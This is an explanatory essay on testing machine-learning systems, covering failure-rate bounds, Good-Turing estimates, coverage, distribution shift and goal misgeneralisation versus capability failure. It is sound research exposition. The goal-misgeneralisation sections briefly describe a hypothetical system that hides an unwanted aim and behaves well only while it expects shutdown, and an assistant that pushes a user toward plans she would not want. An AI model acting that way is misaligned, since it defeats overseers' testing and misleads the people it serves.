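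Companies put the cars on the road anyway. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. By the company's own count, they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That distance is almost exactly what the death-free test requires, but the taxis pass only if nobody died, and miles driven by older versions of the software count only if no update made the car more dangerous.

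Crashes are much more common than deaths, so testers can measure their rate much sooner. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) estimated from RAND's graph that about one million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. He argued that crash rates may be the better measure, since seat belts and airbags will protect people in driverless cars too. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, compared with about 203 for human drivers over the same distance, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

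Estimating a self-driving car's death rate from its crash rate requires assuming that its crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. That is reasonable for minor collisions in traffic, but less safe for the failures distinctive to learned systems. A car that does not recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing may not brake at all, and a few such crashes could raise the death rate while hardly changing the crash rate.

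### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three treats all inputs alike. Testers may also want to know how often the system will meet a type of input that their tests never included. They can estimate this with the Good-Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It uses the number of types that appear exactly once in a sample. If a sample of *n* inputs contains *s* such types, the chance that the next input is of a new type is about *s*/*n*. With 400 such types among 10,000 inputs, about 4% of later inputs will be of types not in the sample.

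Shuffling the 10,000 inputs and looking at the last one shows why the estimate works. The last input's type is new compared with the other 9,999 exactly when it appears once in the whole sample. That is true of 400 inputs, and each input is equally likely to be last, so the chance is 400 in 10,000. The next real input arrives after 10,000 others instead of 9,999, so its type is very slightly less likely to be new, and the estimate is on average very slightly too high.

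With a sample this large, the estimate is accurate whatever the distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case average squared error is at most about 0.62/*n*, which for 10,000 inputs means a typical error below 0.8 percentage points. The estimate is less precise for small samples. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answered the same question about oil producers 15 times. It gave six different answers, three of which appeared only once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. This is close to the 21% that the paper assumes as the true value, but one more or one fewer answer that appeared only once would have changed the estimate by almost seven percentage points.

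Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using *s*/*n* to decide when software is ready for release. They treat each report from a trial user as a draw and each distinct defect as a type. The result, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%. The estimate was still too low in 47% of the samples, and a developer deciding whether to release has only one sample.

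The estimate depends on how people sort inputs into types. If every photograph counts as its own type, each type appears once and the estimate is 100%. If the only types are "day" and "night", the estimate is almost certainly zero. The 4% also includes inputs of new types that the system will handle well, so it is not a failure rate.

### Why learners memorise rare examples

Types that appear once are a problem for training too. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, set out to explain why neural networks fit almost every training example, even odd or mislabelled ones, when textbooks warned that this would harm them on new inputs. He defines memorisation as the difference an example makes to the answer on that same example:

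mem = Pr[correct label when trained with it] − Pr[correct label when trained without it]

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it has seen it.

In his theory, each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles, and a learner may have to see an example of a subpopulation before it can label others like it. Some subpopulations that appear once in *n* training examples have a true frequency of about 1/*n*, so memorising the label helps on later inputs. Others are outliers that will practically never recur. The learner cannot distinguish the two from one example. Memorising an outlier increases error only slightly, and ignoring a useful example increases it more, so the best policy is to memorise both.

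Feldman calculates the error for a distribution with 50,000 types in which the *i*-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only example of their type. A learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary. With ten equally common labels, even the best learner gets about 15% of new inputs wrong, because the Good-Turing estimate puts about 17% of new inputs in types that the training set lacks, and a guess among ten labels is wrong nine times in ten.

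By design, the theory assumes that the learner cannot infer one type's label from the others. Real images of different birds have much in common, so a real learner should do better on unseen types than the theory predicts. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

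Some evidence from real data supports the idea that memorising rare examples helps a model with similar inputs. Training methods that protect privacy prevent a model from memorising individual labels, and in results that Feldman cites, they lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. The additional errors tend to be on atypical examples. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found training images whose removal made the model fail on a similar-looking, unusual test image but hardly affected its results on the rest of the test. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their parts.

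Rare inputs are scarce in test data as well as in training data. A type of input that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of being absent from a test set of 10,000. If it appears once and the system passes, the formula behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 95% on the system's failure rate for that type.

### What "coverage" counts

Engineers report coverage in several ways, and the same system can have nearly complete coverage by one measure and almost none by another. One measure is the share of traffic covered, which weights each type of input by how often it occurs. In the Good-Turing example, the tests cover about 96% of traffic, but this figure doesn't measure how much harm the other 4% could do.

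Combination testing aims to cover combinations of conditions regardless of how often they occur. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give 1,048,576 combinations, but pairwise testing requires only that, for every pair of conditions, both are present in some test, both are absent in some test, and each appears without the other in some test. Eight tests are enough. In the first, all the conditions are absent. Each condition is then present in four of the other seven tests, with a different set of four for each condition. There are 35 such sets, enough for all 20 conditions. Any two sets of four overlap because there are only seven tests to choose from, so every pair of conditions is present together in at least one test. Because the sets differ, each condition also appears without the other.

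This saves a huge number of tests, but eight tests can easily miss a failure that requires three conditions at once. For example, a car might handle workers with signs, workers with poles, and signs on poles, but still fail on Koopman's construction worker, who combines all three by holding a stop sign on a loose pole. The tester also has to list the conditions beforehand. Because the eight tests are not drawn from real traffic, passing them gives no bound on the failure rate.

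Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates above some threshold. The idea comes from ordinary software, where tests that never run a line of code cannot reveal a bug in it. But most units in a neural network contribute to many different answers, so activating a unit once checks very little of what it does. Pictures of stars in their usual corners could activate every unit of the star and moon network without revealing what it does with a star in the top left. Drawing on a seminar of specialists, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) judge in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that testing based mainly on neuron coverage provides limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. The star example gives a reason to expect this, but their judgment is expert opinion and not an experimental result.

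The most relevant kind of coverage for safety is the share of hazards that the tests exercise, which is also the hardest kind to measure. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as when a working camera and network misread an unusual scene. It divides scenarios by whether they are safe and whether developers know about them. Developers can test and fix the known unsafe scenarios one by one, but they first have to discover the unknown unsafe ones through analysis, simulation searches or driving. They aim to make the set that remains undiscovered acceptably small.

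Testers cannot calculate what share of hazards they have covered, because they do not know how many remain unknown. The Good-Turing estimate is a partial substitute. Analysts sort every event from a long period of ordinary driving into types, and the share of events whose type occurred only once estimates how often the car will meet a type not yet on the list. But the estimate depends on which types the analysts thought to distinguish. A test car may pass hundreds of people in yellow clothing, and if the analysts file them all under "pedestrian", any hazard specific to yellow clothing stays unknown.

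### When use changes

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that inputs are as frequent in testing as they are in real use. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas illustrate this by comparing user trials with fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of random inputs to make software crash. Testers can calculate *s*/*n* with either method, but with fuzzing it estimates how often the random generator would trigger a new bug. A bug that the generator almost never triggers could be on the sign-in screen, where users would often encounter it.

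Tests that matched real use when the testers ran them can stop matching it later. Suppose a system always fails on one type of request, which makes up one request in 10,000. It has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a random sample, and if it does, the testers will correctly report an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. If a new group of customers then raises that type to one request in 100, the unchanged system will fail on 1% of requests, ten times the bound.

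If no input becomes more than *k* times as common as it was when testers drew the tests, the failure rate can rise at most *k*-fold, and the bound becomes 3*k*/*n*. To keep the same bound when *k* is 100, testers need a hundred times as many clean tests. If an input that had no chance of appearing in the tests can appear later, *k* is infinite and no number of clean tests gives a bound.

Sheahan and Carroll measured what an old sample misses by comparing failure rates in 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 with those in recent use of the same models. The estimates from the old conversations were often close for ordinary chat. For six kinds of failure connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks, the errors in the estimates were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. A larger sample of the old conversations would have helped little, because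 they contain hardly any agentic work.

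## Telling inability from an unsettled aim

A failure rate counts every wrong output, whatever the cause. Two systems that each fail on one request in 1,000 may need different repairs, because one might be unable to do what the request requires while the other is able to but does something else.

### One agent, two failures

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a single agent that fails in both ways. The agent moves through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. Its makers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The agent gained reward for entering the correct next sphere, lost reward for entering a wrong one, and could observe the rewards it had already received. In training, it was often accompanied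 by an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes vanished partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone.

When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They then restored the normal view and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered around the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed the anti-expert and was penalised repeatedly. It did far worse than a program that moved at random. Standing still would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

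Shah and colleagues wanted the agent to notice the first penalty, leave the partner and search for the correct order itself. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent never earned anything for following the partner. But "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "follow the partner" led to the same behaviour whenever the partner was an expert, so training did not distinguish between them. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that this failure arose unintentionally in earlier work on how agents learn from one another.

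### Three definitions

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) informally distinguishes capability failure, where an agent acts incompetently outside its training distribution, from goal misgeneralisation, where it competently advances the wrong aim there. This distinction easily separates the upside-down view from the misleading partner, but the observer still has to judge what counts as competent.

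Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace that judgement with a comparison of probabilities. An observer records a trajectory τ, meaning the sequence of states and actions, and considers two explanations for it. Either an "agent" produced τ while trying to obtain some reward *R*, or a "device" produced it by running a fixed rule *d* with no regard to the outcome. The observer spreads prior weight η over the possible rewards and over the possible rules, and then works out how probable each explanation makes the trajectory:

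*p*agt(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over rewards

*p*dev(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over rules

Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and *p*agt is on average larger than *p*dev. A common choice makes *p*(τ | *R*) proportional to e raised to the reward that the trajectory τ collects. The observer can also use the calculation to infer which reward the agent seems to be pursuing.

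Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid maze, where reaching each accessible square was a separate candidate aim. In the table, smaller numbers in the two middle columns mean more probable trajectories.

| Behaviour in the maze | −log *p*agt | −log *p*dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
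| Gets stuck after the starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classified the stuck policy as a "device" at odds of about 14 to 1, and left no doubt that the policy that went to the wrong place was an "agent". But it does not scale, because somebody has to supply a sensible prior over aims and, as Langosco and colleagues concede, the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

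It also leaves out whether the agent could have done the right thing, a condition that Shah and colleagues add. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little further training. Goal misgeneralisation then requires that the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but, without tuning, behaves in a way that fits some other aim and not the intended one.

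The paper's simplest example is a program that learns to book flights from a traveller's past choices. It scores each flight by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the one with the highest score. Alice prefers cheap flights, strongly dislikes stops and dislikes night flights, so her weights are (−1, −5, −3). The program happens to settle on (1, −5, 2), which favours expensive flights and night flights. The first two trips below are from the paper, and the third is an added illustration.

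| Trip | Cost | Stops | Night | Score, Alice's weights | Score, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| 2, Alice's choice | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | no | −4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights reproduce Alice's two choices. On the third trip, where both flights are non-stop, the program books the expensive night flight. Anyone can correct this by typing in three different weights, so the program was capable of booking the right flight. If Alice wanted the trip with the fewest daytime flights, the program would have a capability failure, because it has no input that counts daytime flights and no choice of weights would make it pick that trip.

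The definitions can disagree about the agent with the misleading partner. To do what its makers intended, the agent has to get around obstacles, infer from a penalty that its partner is wrong, and then find the right order alone. If light tuning would bring out these abilities, the failure is goal misgeneralisation under all three definitions. If not, it is a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, but still goal misgeneralisation under those of Ngo and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues. Shah and colleagues' definition is more useful for choosing a repair. Either of the others is adequate for estimating the damage, because there it matters more that the agent acts effectively in the wrong direction than whether tuning could bring out the missing abilities.

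An agent that gets stuck when its view is turned upside down may show neither inability nor goal misgeneralisation. If a few minutes of practice with inverted images restored its performance, it would count as capable in that setting. But getting stuck isn't the pursuit of another aim, so the failure wouldn't be goal misgeneralisation either.

### "What's 6?"

Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require reinforcement learning, or even any change to a model's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each, a user asks for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3, and the computer asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer.

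Gopher handled expressions with one unknown and with three. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it responded "What's 6?" and then gave the answer, 8, when the user replied "6". It always produced at least one question before answering. All ten examples contained at least one unknown, so they fit both the rule "ask about each unknown" and the rule "ask something, then answer".

Gopher's correct answer one turn later shows that it could do the arithmetic. The prompt also told it to give the value "when the values of all variables are known", which most people would take to cover an expression without variables. So the makers had stated what they wanted, but the model still followed a pattern in the examples. Gopher is an old model, and current ones may well not make this particular mistake.

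### When the makers have not decided

To say that a system learned the wrong aim, we have to assume there was a right one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out occasions when the red line was in the way. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". The training data didn't show whether colour or shape was the right feature to follow, just as it didn't settle the right feature in the stars and moons example.

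The same thing happens with products. InstructGPT was a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that it was trained mostly on innocent questions, where "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" lead to the same response. If it learned the first aim for that reason, this would be goal misgeneralisation. But the labellers who compared answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model learned what they taught it. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers were split, with some rewarding such answers and others penalising them.

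If the labelers were split on these questions, there was no intended solution. More labels from the same people would measure the split more precisely without resolving it. A company can check for such a split by asking several of the people responsible to write down, separately, what the system should do with the disputed input. If their answers differ, they need to settle the policy before anyone can say whether the model is at fault.

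### Tests that separate the causes

Once the makers agree on what they want, a few practical tests help to tell why the system didn't do it.

| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Light tuning | Corrects this input and others like it | The ability was there |
| Light tuning | Works no better than on a model trained from scratch | Inability |
| Clearer instructions | Correct the behaviour | The ability was there and the aim was unclear |
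| Clearer instructions | Change nothing | Inability, or an aim that instructions don't reach |
| Retraining with new random seeds | Each model follows a consistent rule, but not the same one | Training left the behaviour open |
| Retraining with new random seeds | Errors have no pattern within or between models | Inability |
| Asking the model what was wanted | It describes the right behaviour but does something else | It understood the request, so the aim or the execution is at fault |
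| Asking the model what was wanted | It describes the wrong behaviour | It misunderstood, or nobody had told it |

Light tuning is the most informative of these, but it needs a comparison. Suppose a model gets 5% of some rare type of input right, and 90% after training on 50 examples of it. The tuning may have brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. If a fresh model trained on the same 50 examples reaches only 20%, most of the ability was already there. Testers should also score the tuned model on rare inputs that differ from the 50 in irrelevant ways, because small sets of examples have shortcuts too. Successful tuning is stronger evidence than failed tuning, since a better prompt or set of examples might still work.

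Rewriting the instructions takes little effort, so it makes sense to try it first. If the rewrite doesn't help, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. In the "What's 6?" example, the model failed even though the prompt already contained the instruction and the model could do the sum.

Agreement among retrained models is also weak evidence, because inductive bias can favour the same wrong behaviour in every run. In each of Langosco and colleagues' main experiments, including one with the video game CoinRun, the agents learned the same wrong aim regardless of the random seed.

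Testers can question only systems that use language, and a good answer doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life, which always meant booking restaurants. When the pandemic comes, the assistant has enough information to predict that she would rather meet by video, but it still books restaurants and tries to persuade her to go. If testers asked it what she wanted, it might well answer correctly. That would usefully rule out a lack of information, but it wouldn't show that the assistant would do what she wanted. Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system that pursues an unwanted aim but behaves well as long as it expects its makers to shut it down otherwise. Such a system would give good answers when questioned, and would probably pass the other behavioural tests too.

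### Why greater skill can make things worse

A system that can't handle an input may need more examples of that type, a larger model or a better sensor, but one with the wrong aim needs information that distinguishes that aim from the intended one. The agent that followed the anti-expert already moved well, and more practice with reliable partners would not have taught it to stop.

Better skills could even increase the harm. Suppose the partner leads the agent to ten spheres, and the agent reaches each one with probability *q*. Each correct sphere earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1 point. The agent's expected score is 10*q* with an expert partner and −10*q* with a partner that is always wrong. Training that raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 improves the expected score with the expert from 5 to 9, but lowers it with the other partner from −5 to −9.

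Ngo and colleagues make the point about agents that plan explicitly. One of their examples, PlaNet, has a learned model of how the world responds to actions and a separate learned model of reward. It generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each will lead, and uses the total predicted reward to refine its plan. A more accurate world model makes its plans work out as predicted, which reduces capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement helps the agent get more of whatever the reward model overvalues. It is less certain how far this carries over to systems without a separate reward model, and Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how much such systems plan towards goals at all. The arithmetic about the partner still applies without planning, as long as the agent gets better at something that is usually, but not always,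 what its makers want.

More varied training can also turn a failure of ability into a failure of aim. According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained in too narrow a range of environments tends to memorise sequences of actions, which fail as soon as anything changes. An agent needs more varied training to learn skills that survive the change, and only then can it use those skills for the wrong purpose. A team that sees its system stop getting stuck on unusual inputs has made the system more capable, but should still check that the system is pursuing the intended goal.

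### Systems that flag the input themselves

Nobody can run these tests on an input that hasn't arrived yet, so researchers have tried to build systems that detect a doubtful input during use and stop, ask, or hand it to a person.

The simplest approach is a detector that scores how much an input differs from the training data, for instance by using the model's confidence in its answer, and raises an alarm above some threshold. This is hard because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Among 10,000 inputs, it will raise about 500 false alarms and one real one. A team can accept this if false alarms cause little disruption, but not if each one stops a car.

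Such a detector is also poorly suited to failures caused by an unsettled aim, because the input can be familiar. An upside-down view is unlike anything in training, so a detector has a good chance of catching it. But each moment with the anti-expert looks ordinary, with the usual spheres, obstacles and partner, and only the run of penalties is unusual. The expression 6 + 2 is more familiar than most things a language model reads, so a detector is unlikely to flag it.

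Shah and colleagues suggest instead that the system keep many rules that fit the training data and defer to a person when the rules disagree. The rules can come from an ensemble of separately trained networks or from Bayesian methods that weight every rule by its probability. In the flight example, a program that kept both sets of weights would book Alice's first two trips without a question and ask her about the third. Shah and colleagues also warn of drawbacks. If the system acts only when all its rules agree, it may hardly act at all. With 20 rules that each depart from the majority on a different, random 2% of new inputs, at least one would do so on about a third of those inputs. If the system averages over the rules instead, its decisions depend heavily on the prior weight given to each rule. And if all members of an ensemble have learned the same wrong aim, as agents from different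 seeds did in Langosco and colleagues' experiments, they will agree and the system won't defer to a person.

DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate"), which Lee, Yao and Finn published in 2022, deals with that last problem by deliberately making the rules differ. It trains one network with several outputs, or heads, using labelled data and a pool of unlabelled inputs from the setting where the system will work. Every head has to fit the labelled data, while a penalty on the mutual information between the heads' answers pushes those answers to be statistically independent on the unlabelled pool. A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that got them right.

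In the stars and moons example, the labelled data would be the original 4,000 images and the pool would be images with shapes anywhere. One head might settle on location and another on shape. They would disagree about a star in the top left, and a single label would decide between them. Lee, Yao and Finn found in experiments on images and text that the method could recover the intended feature even when the labelled data didn't distinguish it from an easier cue. But if the pool contained no star in the top left, nothing would train the heads to disagree about such an image. With only two heads, it is also possible that neither would use shape; one might count white pixels instead. The method can therefore identify the intended rule only from among those its heads have learned, and only for the kinds of input it was given.

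Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies a similar idea to agents whose makers write the reward by hand. An ordinary agent takes the written reward literally everywhere. With this method, the agent treats it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. If *w* is the reward the designer wrote, *M* the environment they wrote it for, and *w*\* what they really want, then

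*P*(*w*\* | *w*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*w* | *w*\*, *M*) *P*(*w*\*)

In the best-known test, a designer wrote a reward for simulated terrain with grass and dirt paths, and the agent then had to cross terrain that also contained lava. Because the original terrain had no lava, the designer would have written the same reward whether they thought lava was harmless or disastrous, so the agent cannot infer lava's value from that reward. An agent that plans cautiously under this uncertainty goes around the lava. It would also avoid a harmless flower bed if the original terrain had none, which is the excessive caution Shah and colleagues warn about. The agent must also recognize that lava is new. If it classifies lava as dirt, it fails because of limited capability, and uncertainty about the reward will not help.

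### How often leading models guess

Chatbots have the simplest version of this option, which is to answer that they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures how often they take it with a test of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

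The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. In November 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figures published in late October in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranged more widely, from 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

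A model can have a low rate without knowing a lot, or a high rate without getting most of its answers wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The figures marked "about" below are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
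| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to more than half and left the rest unanswered. Overall, it gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, but also many more correct ones.

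When a model gives a wrong date for an obscure event, it lacks the fact, which is a capability failure, and it answers anyway, which may reflect an unsettled aim. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score, so a model that learns to do well on such tests learns to guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, as in the net score, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half.

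Some evidence suggests that guessing can change without much change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, on an older set of questions, that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose only modestly. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Still, a model can decline a question only if it can tell that it doesn't know the answer. The rate reflects both that skill and the model's tendency to guess, and doesn't show how much each contributes.

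It also does not measure how a model behaves when the aim is unclear. Gopher did not lack a fact when it asked "What's 6?", and a model that declines every obscure question could still misunderstand what someone wants from an easy one.

### Does the line hold for classifiers?

The distinction comes from agents that move around and visibly head somewhere, whereas a classifier only produces labels. Langosco and colleagues accept that the two failures are hard to separate in classifiers. In reinforcement learning, they tie capability to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding the reward, but a classifier has no such division. Shah and colleagues nevertheless apply their definition to image models. In one dermatology case, an algorithm was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They suggest reading this as competent pursuit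 of the aim "detect rulers", but it is just as natural to say that the algorithm was bad at detecting tumours.

Light tuning lets engineers tell inability from an unsettled aim, and choose a repair, without deciding whether a classifier "has" an aim. They can retrain only the network's last layer on a small set of lesions photographed without rulers. If accuracy rises quickly, the network had already learned to extract the features of tumours, but its last layer gave them too little weight. If accuracy hardly changes, the network hasn't learned those features.

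The test may also show that both descriptions are true of one system. Training left the rule open for the star and moon network, which relied on location. Because location was enough, the network may never have learned to recognize shape, as the intended rule requires, so light tuning might well fail on it. An aim left unsettled in training can therefore lead to an inability by the time an unusual input arrives.

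An agent can also lack a clear aim. Almost any behaviour is optimal for some aim, so a determined observer could say that the agent with the inverted view was trying to stand near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues therefore look for a "non-trivial task" at which the system does nearly as well as possible, but someone still has to judge which tasks are trivial. An agent with a real aim may also have more than one. The reinforcement learning method that Langosco and colleagues used trains two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of a level, while the actor kept moving right and passed through the wall when the experimenters made it permeable.

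Another of their agents failed in both ways within a single episode. It was trained in a maze with few keys and many chests, where opening a chest earned reward and used up a key. In a maze with more keys than chests, it competently pursued the wrong aim, going out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Occasionally it then spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. Training on more mazes with spare keys could teach it to stop collecting extra keys, but it would also have to learn that the pictures are not keys.

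## Experiments that change the training data

To test whether different training data would correct a wrong aim, experimenters can change one thing in the data, train again, and see which rule the new system follows. The first experiments to do this for goal misgeneralisation used small video games. Others have used photographs, robots and large language models.

### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't do well by memorising a few routes. In Langosco and colleagues' version, every training level had the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the experimenters put the coin in random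 places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested how much variety in training would stop agents in the video game CoinRun from running to the end of a level without getting the coin. Each agent trained with the coin placed at random, instead of at the end, in a different share of its levels. The paper counted two kinds of failure separately. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end. In goal misgeneralisation, it reached the end but missed the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and more random placement reduced it further.

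The experimenters counted deaths and stalls on training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, but counted missed coins on levels where the coin was placed randomly. The count of deaths and stalls therefore doesn't show whether agents moved less skilfully when the coin was somewhere unusual.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end hit the visible coin more often than that, so they seem to have been slightly drawn to it.

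Rough arithmetic suggests why 2% can be enough. Suppose an agent running to the right misses half of the randomly placed coins. It loses 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 points per level on average, or 1% of the available reward. The loss is small, but it always favours going to the coin, and the other 98% of levels favour neither rule, because both work there.

The kind of variety in the training data also matters. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, where it was always in the top right corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, and enlarged the region in steps from size 1 to size 16. Agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner had become an unreliable guide. But going to the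 corner still brings an agent close to any cheese near it, so small displacements have little effect on this behavior. In CoinRun, by contrast, a few coins placed anywhere had a large effect. The two games differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough.

Varying the training data doesn't help if the feature that matters stays fixed. The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line had trained on many mazes with the line in different places, but the line was always yellow. The agent that collected spare keys had also trained on varied layouts, but always with twice as many chests as keys. Since there was a chest for every key, collecting keys was almost as good a guide to reward as opening chests, and it gave the agent something to pursue more often.

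Researchers have begun to predict which aim an agent will pick up. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that were trained to reach one object, or two objects in sequence, and then had to choose between two objects in an unfamiliar setting. A statistical model with a few parameters fitted their choices well. This is encouraging, but the experimenters knew which objects they had used in training and in the tests, and nobody has such a list for a chatbot.

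### When success creates the unfamiliar state

The experimenters moved the coin and the cheese themselves, but in two simulations by Shah and colleagues, the agent created the new situation by doing well at its task.

In the first, Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a grid collecting apples worth 1 point each. It loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, and when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while any monsters remain, and then to collect apples.

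The experimenters trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields scores nearly as well as one that prefers them only when they are useful. The agent trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and it ate fewer apples than the agent trained on 200. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. Its training episodes were shorter than the test episodes, but they included periods without monsters.

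The 25-step agent's training data contained evidence against its habit of preferring shields, because apples earned points and shields never did. But in short episodes the habit lowered the score so little that training did not remove it. The agent's behaviour fell somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended policy.

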